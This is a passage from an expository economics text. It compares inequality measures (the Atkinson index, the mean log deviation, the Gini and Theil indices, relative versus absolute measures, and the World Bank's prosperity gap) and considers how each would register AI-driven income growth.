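In his 1970 paper, Atkinson imagined an impartial judge who thinks that an extra unit of income does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. He asked what income, if everyone received the same amount, this judge would consider as good as the actual distribution, and called it the equally distributed equivalent income. Creedy (2021) sets out the derivation in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*.

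The judge values an income x at x^(1−ε)/(1−ε), or at ln x if ε = 1, and averages these values over the population. The parameter ε is the judge's inequality aversion. If everyone received the same income y, the average would be y^(1−ε)/(1−ε). Setting the two averages equal gives

y = (average of x^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)),

and the Atkinson index is A = 1 − y/μ. With ε = 1, y is the geometric mean, which is 13.8 in the ten-person society, and A = 1 − 13.8/20 = 0.311. With ε = 2, y is the harmonic mean, 10.5, and A = 0.476. A judge with ε = 2 would therefore accept losing 47.6% of all income if the society shared the rest equally.

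Atkinson explained ε with a thought experiment about a leaky bucket. Someone carries a unit of income from a richer person to a poorer one, and part of it leaks out on the way. The judge approves the transfer if the fraction that arrives is more than (poorer income / richer income)^ε.

| ε | Equivalent income | Atkinson index | Must arrive if the donor has twice the recipient's income | Must arrive if the donor has 80 and the recipient 4 |
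|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.4 | 0.178 | 71% | 22% |
| 1 | 13.8 | 0.311 | 50% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 11.9 | 0.406 | 35% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 10.5 | 0.476 | 25% | 0.25% |

With ε = 1, the judge accepts a 50% loss when the richer person has twice the poorer person's income, and a 95% loss when the richer person has twenty times as much. With ε = 2, the judge accepts a transfer across the twentyfold gap even if only 1/400 of the money reaches the poorest person. Many people who find the first column of losses reasonable may reject the second, so comparing the columns is a useful check on any proposed ε.

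The two families are closely related. With α = 1 − ε,

A = 1 − (1 + α(α − 1) GE(α))^(1/α),

and for ε = 1 this becomes A = 1 − e^(−MLD), or 1 − e^(−0.372) = 0.311. Each index is an increasing function of the other, so they always rank distributions in the same order. The Theil index has α = 1 and would therefore need ε = 0. A judge with no inequality aversion doesn't mind who gets the money, so the Atkinson index is then zero for every distribution. An α above 1 would correspond to a judge who likes inequality. The Atkinson family therefore covers only the part of the entropy family that is more sensitive to low incomes than the Theil index is. For small ε, A is close to ε times the Theil index. The US Census Bureau reported a Theil index of 0.416 for 2017 and an Atkinson index of 0.100 at ε = 0.25.

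The equivalent income is useful for tracking the effects of AI because it combines growth and distribution. Suppose AI raises the richest person's income from 80 to 120 and changes nobody else's. The mean rises by 20%, to 24. With ε = 1, the Atkinson index rises from 0.311 to 0.402, but the equivalent income also rises by 4%, from 13.8 to 14.4. With ε = 2, the equivalent income rises by only 0.4%. By this standard the society is slightly better off and considerably more unequal, and an inequality index alone would show only the rise in inequality. The same arithmetic shows how much growth would offset a given rise in inequality. If the Atkinson index rises from 0.25 to 0.30, the mean has to grow by 7.1% for the judge to consider the society as well off as before.

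### Cowell and Flachaire's case for the MLD

Cowell and Flachaire (2018), in *Inequality Measurement and the Rich*, object to a property that the Gini and the Theil index share. In their example, seven people have incomes of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, with a mean of 4.86. The person with 5, already above the mean, gets a raise to 7.

| | Before the raise | After the raise |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.361 | 0.357 |
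| Theil index | 0.216 | 0.214 |
| MLD | 0.254 | 0.263 |

A raise can move someone further above the mean and still lower the Gini and the Theil index. The raise widens the gaps between incomes, but it also raises the mean, by which these measures divide, and in such cases the second effect is larger. Cowell and Flachaire propose a principle, monotonicity in distance, that rules this out. Under this principle, if two distributions differ only in one person's income, the distribution in which that income is further from the point of equality is more unequal.

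They then prove that only two kinds of measure satisfy five assumptions: monotonicity in distance, anonymity, continuity, a form of scale invariance, and an independence condition. The independence condition means that an income two distributions share can't affect how they rank. One kind is the absolute Gini, which is half the average income gap between two people, not divided by the mean. The other is a family much like the entropy family, with a parameter α and a reference point that stands for equality.

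Making the family's indices independent of the currency requires choosing what to divide by. Dividing by the mean gives the usual entropy indices. These satisfy the principle of transfers, but for any α other than 0 they violate monotonicity in distance in some distributions. Dividing by the median avoids those violations when α is at least 0 and the distribution is skewed like real incomes. But it breaks the principle of transfers, because a transfer can change the median. For example, if the middle person gives half a unit to the person just below, incomes of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 become 1, 2.5, 2.5, 5 and 10, and the Gini divided by the median instead of the mean rises from 0.560 to 0.656.

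At α = 0 the choice of divisor makes no difference, because the index is the log of the ratio of the mean to the geometric mean either way. So the MLD and the absolute Gini are the only measures that satisfy both principles. The absolute Gini doubles when every income doubles, so only the MLD also meets the usual scale invariance requirement.

The pivotal income helps to explain the result. It is the income below which a small raise lowers the index and above which a small raise increases it. Corvalan proposed the idea for the Gini in 2014, and Creedy applies it to the Atkinson index, for which the pivotal income is μ(1 − A)^((ε−1)/ε). This equals the mean only when ε = 1. In the ten-person society it is 24.3 for ε = 0.5, so a small raise for someone with 22 would lower inequality. The error is reversed for ε = 2, where the pivotal income is 14.5 and a small raise for the person with 16,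 who earns less than the mean, increases the index.

The anomaly is not necessarily a fault. In the seven-person example, the average gap between two people grew by 4.7% while the mean grew by 5.9%, and inequality measured relative to the mean should fall when gaps grow more slowly than the mean. The person who got the raise also moved closer to the two people above. Someone can reasonably think this made the society more equal, so monotonicity in distance is a value judgment that people may reject. The principle of transfers is also debatable. Creedy notes that some people don't regard a transfer from the richest person to the second richest as equalizing, because it widens the distance between the top two and everyone else.

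The anomaly also concerns people who are less rich than the paper's title suggests. In a large population, a raise lowers the Gini if the recipient's rank is below (1 + G)/2. *The Evolution of Income Inequality in the United States* (Akram and Mamun, 2026) reports a Gini of 0.488 for US household incomes in 2024, which puts the dividing line at the 74th percentile. Their figures imply a mean household income of about $121,000, which is in the second-highest fifth of households. The anomaly therefore affects only the households in that fifth between the mean and the 74th percentile. For the Theil index, the band extends further, to about $188,000. A raise for a household in the top 1% increases both measures.

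### Where the American increase came from

Cowell and Flachaire applied the Gini and the MLD to Census Bureau data on the United States. Between 1994 and 2016 the Gini grew by 0.33% a year and the MLD by 1.54% a year, between four and five times as fast. In Great Britain neither measure had a significant trend over almost the same period. Cowell and Flachaire concluded that the Gini had significantly understated the American increase and that researchers should prefer the MLD. They kept this conclusion in the version that the *Review of Income and Wealth* published in 2024.

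Part of the difference comes from units. The MLD is roughly proportional to the square of the Gini, so it grows about twice as fast in percentage terms even when the whole distribution stretches evenly. In Britain between 1979 and 1990, the Gini rose by 34% and the MLD by 86%. If US incomes followed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of incomes form a bell curve, the Gini's rise from 0.436 in 1994 to 0.464 in 2016 would have come with a 15% rise in the MLD. The MLD actually rose 33%, from 0.474 to 0.629, so something other than an even stretch must explain the rest. To adjust for the difference in units, Cowell and Flachaire convert the MLD to the Atkinson index with ε = 1, which grows more slowly than the MLD but still much faster than the Gini.

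The 1994 redesign of the survey can't explain these growth rates, because they start in 1994, after the jump in their series. Between 1992 and 1993 the MLD rose by 12.6%, by far its largest rise in the half century, and the Gini rose by 5.6%. The redesign does make comparisons between the 1980s and later decades unreliable.

A paper about the rich naturally suggests a boom at the top, which can be tested using the income shares that Akram and Mamun report from the same survey, without adjustment for household size. If every household received the average income of its own fifth of the population, the MLD would measure only the gaps between fifths. Subtracting that value from the published MLD leaves the inequality within fifths.

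| US household income | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bottom fifth | 3.8% | 3.6% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Share of the top 5% | 18.5% | 22.1% | 21.3% | 23.1% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.428 | 0.462 | 0.470 | 0.488 |
| MLD | 0.402 | 0.490 | 0.574 | 0.606 |
| MLD from gaps between fifths | 0.319 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.408 |
| MLD from inequality inside fifths | 0.083 | 0.135 | 0.195 | 0.198 |

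From 2000 to 2010 the share of the top 5% fell, the Gini hardly moved, and the MLD rose by 17%. Over two thirds of that rise came from inequality within income fifths. The top fifth can't account for it. The gap between the top 5% and the rest of that fifth accounts for only 0.010 of the MLD in 1990 and 0.016 in 2024, and the top 5% are too few households for even a large increase in inequality among them to add much. The middle three fifths each cover a narrow range of incomes, so some households' incomes in the bottom fifth must have fallen far below the others'.

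A very small share of households can do this. Suppose that 1.4% of US households reported an income of $100 instead of $10,000. The MLD would rise by 0.063, as much as the entire increase within the fifths from 2000 to 2024. The bottom fifth's share of income would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points, and the Gini would rise by only 0.002. Some households with tiny reported incomes are destitute, but others are living on savings, had a bad year in business, or left some income off the form. The survey counts cash income before tax and excludes food aid and capital gains, so it also understates what some of these households have to live on.

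There is evidence that the bottom really did fall behind. Hardy, Krause and Ziliak (2024) found that US income inequality after taxes and transfers had increased by more than 25% since the mid-1970s, and by as much as 50% when measured by the ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th, which isn't affected by how small the very smallest incomes are. The gap was still widening in 2025, when the income that marks the top tenth rose by 1.7% to $261,300 and the one that marks the poorest tenth slipped to just over $20,000, raising the ratio between them from 12.7 to slightly more than 13 (Rugaber 2026).

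However, in *More Unequal We Stand*, Heathcote, Perri and colleagues found in American survey data from 1967 to 2021 that income inequality kept rising at the top, while movements below the median mostly followed the business cycle. This is hard to reconcile with a large, lasting rise in inequality at the bottom, and it suggests that the lowest reported incomes exaggerate the trend in the mean log deviation (MLD). The pandemic year shows how the MLD reacts to the cycle. Between 2019 and 2020, according to the Census Bureau, the bottom fifth's share of income fell from 3.6% to 3.4% and the top 5%'s share fell from 22.7% to 22.5%. The Gini rose by 0.9%, the Theil index by 1.5% and the MLD by 7.5%.

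So Cowell and Flachaire's recommendation rests on two claims that don't fit together well. The theorem is about raises for people above the mean, while the extra growth they found in the MLD came largely from people far below it. The MLD suits anyone who wants to give most weight to the poorest, provided the data on them are good, but it doesn't fix the Gini's weak response to the rich.

### What the MLD misses at the top

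The indices can be compared by how much each changes when a household receives one more dollar. For the MLD, the change is proportional to 1 − μ/x, where x is the household's income and μ is the mean. This value is 0.90 at ten times the mean and 0.99 at a hundred times the mean, and it never reaches 1. An extra dollar therefore raises the MLD almost as much when it goes to a successful surgeon as when it goes to a billionaire. At a hundredth of the mean, the value is −99, so an extra dollar lowers the MLD.

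A small increase in one person's income x changes the Theil index in proportion to ln(x/μ) − T, where μ is mean income and T is the index. With T at 0.44, its US value in 2024, this expression is −5.0 at a hundredth of the mean, 1.9 at ten times the mean and 4.2 at a hundred times, and it keeps growing with income.

Suppose an AI boom raises the income share of the richest 0.1% from 5% to 10%, while among everyone else the Gini stays at 0.47, the MLD at 0.55 and the Theil index at 0.35. For simplicity, assume the richest 0.1% all have the same income.

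| | Top 0.1% have 5% of income | Top 0.1% have 10% of income | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.495 | 0.522 | +5% |
| MLD | 0.596 | 0.649 | +9% |
| Theil index | 0.480 | 0.682 | +42% |

The MLD rises more than the Gini, in roughly the proportion expected from its units. Only the Theil index shows the boom as a major change. Something similar has happened in the United Kingdom, where the Theil index was 21% higher in 2018 than in 1990 and the Gini only 3% higher. By Cowell and Flachaire's figures, the British MLD rose by 6% between 1990 and 2015.

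The Theil index is sensitive to very high incomes, much as the MLD is to very low ones. Surveys include few very rich households, so if a sample contains a couple of them one year and none the next, the index jumps even though nothing has changed in the country. Using it therefore requires tax records or another reliable source on top incomes. The index also has no Atkinson counterpart, so it can't be expressed as the share of income that someone judging the distribution would give up for equality.

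### Putting the value judgment in the open

The economist Hugh Dalton argued in 1920 that anyone who measures inequality should state the values behind the measurement. Users of the Atkinson index have to do this when they choose ε, and they can explain their choice with the leaky bucket. Creedy regrets that the index is still largely confined to specialist work, while official statistics rely on the Gini, whose users rarely mention that it also involves a value judgment.

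The Gini corresponds to a judge who weights incomes by rank. In a large population, each person's weight is proportional to the fraction of people who are richer. The judge would therefore take a dollar from a household at the 99th percentile even if only 2 cents reached the median household, whether the richer household earned three times as much as the median one or three hundred times as much. Few people who quote the Gini would defend that rule if asked.

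The usual objection is that people disagree about ε, so using the index only replaces an argument about which measure to choose with one about which ε to choose. The disagreement is large. In *Inequality aversion for climate policy*, Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek (2021) collected 435 estimates from 24 studies. Estimates based on income taxes mostly lay between 1 and 2, while those based on foreign aid or on direct transfers between identified people were usually below 1. There was little support for any value above 3.

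Most of the tax estimates assume that governments want every taxpayer to make the same sacrifice, measured by the judge's valuation of income. This gives ε = ln(1 − m)/ln(1 − a), where m is the tax rate on the last unit of income and a is the average rate. For someone who pays 20% on average and 30% on the last unit, ε is 1.6. A flat tax gives exactly 1. Other estimates assume that the government has balanced equality against people's incentive to work, and find the ε that would make the existing tax system the best one. For foreign aid, Del Campo and colleagues estimated ε by comparing how much richer the donor country was than the recipient with how much of the money was lost on the way. Denmark funded education in Zambia although 94% of the money was lost, which implies an ε of 0.67.

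Researchers disagree about ε even for one country. *New estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility for the UK* combined four methods and estimated it at 1.5, with a confidence interval that excluded 1, the British government's official value. *The marginal social valuation of income for the UK* used evidence from taxes, foreign aid and proposed income-linked fines, and put it close to 1. A pound is worth ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income if ε is 1, and about 32 times as much if ε is 1.5.

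Surveys haven't resolved this. Amiel, Creedy and Hurn (1999), in *Measuring Attitudes Towards Inequality*, put leaky-bucket questions to students in Australia and Israel. They found values of ε well below what economists usually assume, and a welfare function based on the Gini generally fitted the answers better than one with a constant ε. *Measuring Inequality Attitudes by Defective Leaky Buckets*, a comment on that study, objects that the questions didn't let the students perceive inequality the way either index measures it. Pirttilä and Uusitalo (2010), in *A 'Leaky Bucket' in the Real World*, surveyed a representative sample instead of students and found that the estimates depended greatly on how they asked the questions.

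More recently, Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 people in the UK how they would weigh one person's life satisfaction against another's. The median inequality-aversion parameter was 0.48. It applies to satisfaction, so it can't be used as ε for income. If extra income adds less to a rich person's satisfaction than to a poor person's, the same respondents should be more averse to gaps in income than to gaps in satisfaction.

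A deeper difficulty with inferring ε from policy is that a tax schedule reflects lobbying and compromise as well as ethics. Del Campo and colleagues call it a "heroic assumption" that existing policies show what is right. They suspect that the values of ε inferred from aid are low because donors know exactly who pays, and because people may care more about their neighbors than about foreigners. If so, the public might show less inequality aversion when a government taxes a few named AI companies to pay for benefits abroad than when it adjusts its income tax.

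People who disagree about ε, and so about how bad inequality is, can still agree on roughly how much it has grown proportionally. Akram and Mamun report that between 1970 and 2024 the US Atkinson index rose from 0.07 to 0.11 at ε = 0.25, from 0.14 to 0.21 at 0.5 and from 0.21 to 0.31 at 0.75. At ε = 1, the MLD implies a rise from 0.31 to 0.45. The levels at ε = 1 are about four times those at ε = 0.25, but every series rose by roughly half.

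When Lorenz curves cross, whether measured inequality rises or falls can depend on ε. Creedy gives an example with eight incomes of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 300, 500 and 1,000. If the lowest falls to 4 and the next rises to 15, inequality falls for any ε below about 1.55 and rises for any higher value. Creedy recommends calculating the index for a wide range of values, since using only one or two could make a tax reform look progressive when a more inequality-averse judge would consider it regressive.

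This also offers a way to use the index without choosing a value of ε. In the earlier example of crossing curves, where the Gini fell and the MLD rose, the Atkinson index falls if ε is less than about 0.55 and rises if it is more. A statistical office could publish that threshold alongside the index. Inequality rose at the values of ε that most tax systems imply. Someone who believes it fell would have to accept an ε below 0.55, and so reject any transfer that loses a third of the money when the recipient has half the donor's income.

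## Relative shares and absolute gains under very fast growth

Apart from Atkinson's equivalent income, none of the measures discussed so far depends on how rich a society is. This matters little when an economy grows by 1% or 2% a year, but it would matter a great deal if AI multiplied average income several times within a generation, because people who agree that the benefits should be "broadly shared" can mean at least three different things by that phrase.

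### Three meanings of "broadly shared"

The weakest meaning of "broadly shared" is that everyone gains something. To test this, economists rank people by income in each of two years, compare the incomes at each percentile and plot the growth rates as a growth incidence curve. The claim fails if the curve drops below zero anywhere.

A more demanding meaning is that everyone gains in proportion. The growth incidence curve is then flat, and relative indices such as the Gini or the Theil stay the same. (An unchanged index doesn't prove proportional growth, since changes in different parts of the distribution can cancel out.)

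Others take "broadly shared" to mean that the poorest should gain most. The usual test compares income growth among the poorest 40% with growth in mean income. One of the United Nations' development targets concerns this group's income growth, as did one of the World Bank's two earlier goals.

Suppose the total income of the ten-person society rises tenfold, from 200 to 2,000, in one of three ways. In the first, nine people's incomes double and the richest person gets the rest of the increase. In the second, every income rises tenfold. In the third, everyone gets an extra 180.

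| | Before | Top-heavy growth | Proportional growth | Equal amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest person's income | 4 | 8 | 40 | 184 |
| Richest person's income | 80 | 1,760 | 800 | 260 |
| Smallest increase at any position | | 2 times | 10 times | 3.25 times |
| Income of the bottom 40% | | 2 times | 10 times | 26.7 times |
| Gini coefficient | 0.466 | 0.813 | 0.466 | 0.047 |

All three versions pass the first test, including the one in which the richest person ends up with 88% of all income. Only the second and third pass a test requiring at least proportional gains for the poor. The poorest have the largest percentage gain only in the third, where they gain no more money than anyone else.

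Between 1974 and 2004, American growth raised incomes in the bottom fifth of households, but raised them far more in the top fifth. Someone could truthfully call that growth broadly shared because both groups gained.

Each test can also miss something. Growth by percentile, like inequality measures, compares positions rather than particular people, so checking that nobody lost requires data that follow the same people over time. Relative indices can improve when everybody is worse off. In some countries, the Gini fell during the pandemic because the poor lost proportionally less than the rich (Lønborg and Yonzan 2026, *Combining Income Growth with Inequality Reduction Benefits Everyone*). The growth rate of the bottom 40% depends mostly on the better-off members of that group. In the ten-person society, the group's income would grow 10% if the person with 10 got a raise of 2.8 and the other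 three got nothing.

### Is scale invariance a value judgment?

Proportional growth leaves the Gini, the Theil index, the Palma ratio and every other relative measure unchanged. But in the ten-person society, tenfold growth has widened the gap between the richest and the poorest person from 76 to 760, and raised the absolute Gini, which is the mean multiplied by the Gini coefficient, from 9.3 to 93.

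*Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) gives a standard version of the usual case for scale invariance, which is that a measure should depend neither on the units of wealth nor on the total amount of it. Hardly anyone disputes the first idea, since counting in cents instead of dollars can't make a society more unequal. The second is a claim about what people should care about when everyone becomes richer. The two look the same in the algebra, because multiplying all the numbers by 100 could mean either a change of units or a hundredfold increase in wealth.

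The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm argued in 1976 that the relative view, in which inequality stays the same when everyone gains the same percentage, is a contestable value judgment. Jenkins (2022), in *Getting the Measure of Inequality*, recalls Kolm's report of meeting many people with moderate views who thought that inequality rises in that case, and stays the same when everyone gains the same amount of money. Kolm called this absolute view "leftist" and the relative view "rightist".

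Niño-Zarazúa, Roope and Tarp (2017), in *Global Inequality*, give one example that favors absolute measures and one that favors relative measures. If every income doubles, relative measures stay the same, but the richest person can buy two yachts instead of one while the poorest can buy two chickens instead of one, and many people would say that inequality has grown. If everyone gets an extra $1 million a year, absolute measures stay the same, although the poorest person is now a millionaire and the old differences hardly matter.

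The political labels fit only while incomes are growing. In 1931, British sailors at Invergordon opposed a pay cut of a shilling a day because it took a larger proportion of their pay than of their officers'. An equal cut leaves absolute inequality unchanged, so here the relative view favored the poorer side. The same would be true if AI lowered wages across the board.

Centrist measures fall between the two views. They rise when all incomes grow by the same percentage and fall when all grow by the same amount. Under Manfred Krtscha's measure, the variance divided by the mean, inequality stays the same when half of each extra dollar is distributed in proportion to current incomes and half is split equally. The next table shows the incomes that would leave inequality unchanged under each view after a tenfold rise in the mean.

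| View | Poorest person (had 4) | Richest person (had 80) | Gap between them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | 40 | 800 | 760 | 20 |
| Krtscha's compromise | 149 | 390 | 240 | 2.6 |
| Absolute | 184 | 260 | 76 | 1.4 |

The compromise is much closer to the absolute view than to the relative one, and it gets closer as growth increases. Centrist measures don't moderate the result of proportional growth either. In that case, both Krtscha's measure (from 22.6 to 226) and the absolute Gini rise tenfold.

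Some centrist measures also have a technical flaw. Those that Kolm and later Bossert and Pfingsten proposed can rank two distributions differently when incomes are converted from dollars to renminbi. Krtscha's measure and the standard deviation avoid this, so one can reject scale invariance and still have rankings that don't depend on the currency.

Experiments by Amiel and Cowell, summarized by Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues, found support for all three views. As incomes rose, more people thought that adding the same amount to every income left inequality unchanged, and somewhat fewer thought that raising every income by the same percentage did. If that pattern holds at much higher incomes, an AI boom would make the absolute view more popular, and official statistics based on relative measures would become less close to what the public means by inequality.

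There are still good reasons to keep relative measures. One is that an absolute measure rises with almost any realistic growth. Adding income to one person lowers the absolute Gini only if that person is below the median. A boom in which every household's income grew by the same percentage would register as a steep rise in inequality, even if it ended poverty. To keep the absolute Gini constant through tenfold growth, a government would have to give the poorest person 46 times their old income and the richest 3.25 times. Few people who worry about inequality would consider it a failure to fall short of that.

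Another reason is that some of what money buys is in fixed supply. If everyone becomes ten times richer, the poorest household is no better able to outbid others for a house near the center of a city. Political influence probably works similarly. For these purposes, the household's relative share matters, and the absolute gap adds no useful information. For goods that AI could make abundant, the poorest household's purchasing power matters, which neither relative nor absolute inequality measures show.

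### World inequality since 1975

Relative and absolute measures show opposite trends in global inequality. Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues estimated the distribution of income among all the world's people by combining national income distributions with GDP per person.

| | 1975 | 2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.739 | 0.631 | −15% |
| Coefficient of variation | 1.899 | 1.650 | −13% |
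| Intermediate Gini (Gini × absolute Gini) | 2,931 | 4,232 | +44% |
| Krtscha's measure | 19,342 | 28,902 | +49% |
| Absolute Gini | 3,964 | 6,703 | +69% |
| Standard deviation | 10,184 | 17,518 | +72% |

The figures imply that the mean income roughly doubled, from about $5,400 to $10,600 in 2005 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. The absolute Gini would have stayed at its 1975 level only if the relative Gini had fallen to 0.37, which is lower than the World Bank's recent figure for the United States alone. Niño-Zarazúa and colleagues calculated that if every country had shared out its 2010 income as evenly as Sweden did, the absolute Gini would still have been well above its 1975 level, while Krtscha's measure would have been below its own 1975 level.

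These estimates cover 77% of the world's population in 1975 and 83% in 2010, and they assume that household incomes add up to GDP, so the exact figures are uncertain. But such errors are unlikely to explain why one measure rose 69% while another fell 15%, since both use the same data.

Relative measures also give different dates for the start of the decline in global inequality. According to UNU-WIDER, the United Nations University's development economics institute, it began in the mid-1970s by measures that give most weight to the bottom 40%, in the early 1990s by the Gini, and in the late 1990s by measures that give most weight to the top 10%. The decline seems to have continued since 2010. Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality* puts the poorest half's share of world consumption at 12% in 2025, up from 7% in 2000, while the top 1%'s share fell. Over the past four decades,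 however, the incomes of the top 0.1% grew faster than those of the poorest half, according to Social Justice Ireland's summary of the *World Inequality Report 2026*. Both findings can be true because they cover different periods and consumption leaves out whatever the rich save.

Relative and absolute measures also diverge within countries. Jenkins finds that the absolute Gini in the United Kingdom rose by about a third over 25 years in which the relative Gini barely changed. From 2010–11 to 2018–19, weekly income rose by £1 (1%) at the 10th percentile and by £57 (5%) at the 90th. The better-off gained more on both measures, but the difference looks far smaller in percentages.

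### Measures that join level and distribution

Relative measures leave out overall growth, so anyone who uses them has to account for it separately. They can publish the mean next to an inequality index or combine the two in a single number.

The simplest combination is the mean multiplied by one minus the Gini, μ(1 − G). This equals the mean minus the absolute Gini, μG. It is also a weighted average of incomes, with weights that fall by rank from 19% for the poorest of the ten people to 1% for the richest.

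Atkinson's equivalent income, μ(1 − A), where A is the Atkinson index, has the same form but lets the user choose the inequality aversion ε.

The World Bank's prosperity gap is the average factor by which people's incomes must be multiplied to reach a standard, currently $28 per person per day. *A New Distribution Sensitive Index for Measuring Welfare, Poverty, and Inequality* (Kraay, Lakner and colleagues, 2023) proposed the measure. Someone on $14 needs twice as much and someone on $7 needs four times as much, so the gap for these two people is 3. People above the standard are included in the average with factors below 1, and a lower gap is better.

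The prosperity gap is the average of 28/x across incomes x, which equals 28 divided by the harmonic mean of incomes. The harmonic mean is Atkinson's equivalent income for ε = 2, so the World Bank's measure ranks societies exactly as equivalent income does at that value. Most income tax systems imply values of ε for which 2 is at the upper end. *Simple Distribution Sensitive Welfare Measures* (Kraay, Lakner and colleagues, 2026) explains that distribution-sensitive measures are rarely used because non-specialists find their formulas or units hard to understand. A multiple of one's own income is easier to grasp than an equivalent income, though it hides the choice of ε.

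The gap is also the product of 28/μ, which depends only on the mean, and μ × (average of 1/x), which depends only on relative inequality. In an earlier World Bank comparison, average income was $17.31 a day in Colombia and $12.40 in Peru, but the inequality factor was 1.8 times as high in Colombia as in Peru. Colombia would have needed an average of $22.60 to match Peru's prosperity gap.

Applied to the three versions of tenfold growth, with incomes in dollars per day, the measures give these results.

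| | Before | Top-heavy growth | Proportional growth | Equal amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean income | 20 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| μ(1 − G) | 10.7 | 37.4 | 106.8 | 190.7 |
| Equivalent income, ε = 1 | 13.8 | 35.0 | 137.9 | 199.0 |
| Equivalent income, ε = 2 | 10.5 | 21.2 | 104.7 | 198.2 |
| Prosperity gap | 2.67 | 1.32 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

Top-heavy growth is a large improvement by all of these measures, even though the Gini rises from 0.466 to 0.813. With ε = 2, the equivalent income roughly doubles, as do the incomes of nine of the ten people, because the richest person's windfall adds almost nothing to it. By μ(1 − G), the society is 3.5 times as well off.

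The difference is extreme if total income rises tenfold and one person gets all 2,000, leaving the other nine with nothing. The Gini is then 0.9 and μ(1 − G) is 20, nearly double its original value. The same happens in a large country if the richest tenth share all the income equally. In both cases, the equivalent income with ε of 1 or more is zero, and the prosperity gap is infinite. Under very fast growth, then, μ(1 − G) can rise while most people become destitute, so anyone who uses it should also publish median or bottom incomes.

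The prosperity gap has the opposite limitation. Doubling the income of someone on $2 a day lowers that person's factor from 14 to 7, while doubling the income of someone on $100 lowers it from 0.28 to 0.14. The measure would barely change if AI enriched or impoverished the middle class of a rich country. Incomes near zero can also dominate it, as they do the MLD. The World Bank's data platform limits this through bottom censoring, which raises the lowest recorded incomes to a floor. *September 2024 Update to the Poverty and Inequality Platform (PIP)* (Aron, Castaneda Aguilar and colleagues, 2024) covers this method among other topics.

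The prosperity gap is a better measure of whether growth reaches the world's poor than the growth of the bottom 40%, which the World Bank used before. The World Bank notes that growth rates of each country's bottom 40% can't be added up into a world figure or broken down by region, whereas the world's prosperity gap is the average over everyone. The gap fell from close to 13 in 1981 to 4.5 in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Shared prosperity constitutes both income growth and inequality reduction*. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) finds that it halved between 1990 and 2013 and has narrowed by barely 1% a year since. An AI boom that reached poor countries should cause a clear break in that trend.

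None of these combinations counts free services, such as a chatbot that gives medical advice, which income statistics miss.

### A Gini-adjusted GDP index for the G7

In June 2026, an independent researcher applied the simplest of these combinations to AI. Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, proposes a Gini-adjusted index of GDP per person as an early warning for governments. For each country and year it is

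(1 − G) × (GDP per person in constant 2015 dollars) / (consumer price index),

divided by the same quantity for 2010, so that every country starts at 1. All three inputs are public, and anyone can check the calculation.

Kandasamy compared the adjusted index with GDP per person in the G7 countries from 2010 to 2026. Relative to 2010, GDP per person was higher than the adjusted index in all seven countries throughout, and the gap widened after 2022. It was largest in the United States, while the adjusted index was almost flat in Italy and Japan. Kandasamy describes the American pattern as automation without absorption, and contrasts it with Denmark and Sweden, which use many industrial robots but spend far more on helping people back into work. A companion paper, *The Human Utility Factor* (2026), uses the results in its case for legal thresholds on automation, redistribution and employment.

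Most of the difference between the two lines probably has nothing to do with distribution. The formula takes GDP in constant dollars, which already excludes inflation, and divides it by consumer prices, which removes inflation a second time. If prices and money incomes both rose by 40% and nothing else changed, the index would fall from 1 to 0.71. Kandasamy replies that the two price indices cover different goods, because one tracks what a country produces and the other what households buy. That is true, but the way to correct for it is to divide GDP in current money by consumer prices once. Kandasamy describes this as a useful check but had not run it.

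In the paper's figures, the American Gini rose from 40.0 to 41.8 on the World Bank's scale, which lowers (1 − G), and so the index, by 3%. Consumer prices rose by 24.6% between January 2019 and March 2026, and deflating by them a second time lowers the index by 20%. Without the second deflation, the American index would have grown only about 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly than GDP per person.

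The projections have the same problem. In the business-as-usual scenario, the G7 average falls by the early 2030s to 0.85, a warning level that Kandasamy chose for illustration. The scenario assumes 3% annual inflation, which alone would lower the index by 28% between 2024 and 2035, while the assumed rise in the Gini would lower it by less than 3%.

Even a corrected index could not show that AI caused a change. Its formula contains no measure of AI, and a fall in (1 − G) looks the same whether it comes from automation, a tax cut or rising interest rates. Kandasamy acknowledges that the timing alone doesn't establish a cause, since the period after 2022 also includes the aftermath of the pandemic. That period also includes a surge in inflation, which directly lowers the index. The difference also widened in Italy and Japan, where AI investment was low, which counts against AI as the main explanation.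 The figures for 2025 are preliminary, and those for 2026 are extrapolated from a single quarter.

Kandasamy also cites layoffs that American employers attributed to AI, which rose from 4,247 in 2023 to 54,836 in 2025. The first figure covers only part of the year, because the firm that counts these layoffs added the category in May 2023. Both figures depend on which reasons employers choose to give, and the 2025 figure is 4.5% of all announced cuts.

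The index could also fail to reflect a real effect of AI. GDP includes profits that companies keep, while the Gini is usually calculated from surveys of household income. If AI companies earned enormous profits and paid no dividends, GDP would rise, the surveyed Gini would stay the same, and the index would rise as though households had shared the profits in proportion to their existing incomes. To separate AI's effect from everything else, researchers would need to compare industries or regions that adopted AI at different speeds but were otherwise on similar paths, and measure incomes the same way in each.

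## Splitting world inequality into parts within and between countries

Kandasamy's index describes one country at a time, so it can't show a gap opening between the G7 and everyone else. A single figure for world inequality might be the same whether AI widened the income gap between Americans and Kenyans while pay evened out inside both countries, or narrowed that gap while pay became more unequal inside both. Economists therefore try to split world inequality into a part that comes from differences between countries' average incomes and a part that comes from inequality within countries.

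Suppose the ten people live in two countries of five. Country A has incomes of 4, 6, 8, 12 and 30, with a mean of 12, and country B has 10, 14, 16, 20 and 80, with a mean of 28. The between-country part is the value of the index when everyone has the mean income of their own country, so five people have 12 and five have 28. Economists call this set of incomes the smoothed distribution. The within-country part is a weighted sum of the index for A and the index for B.

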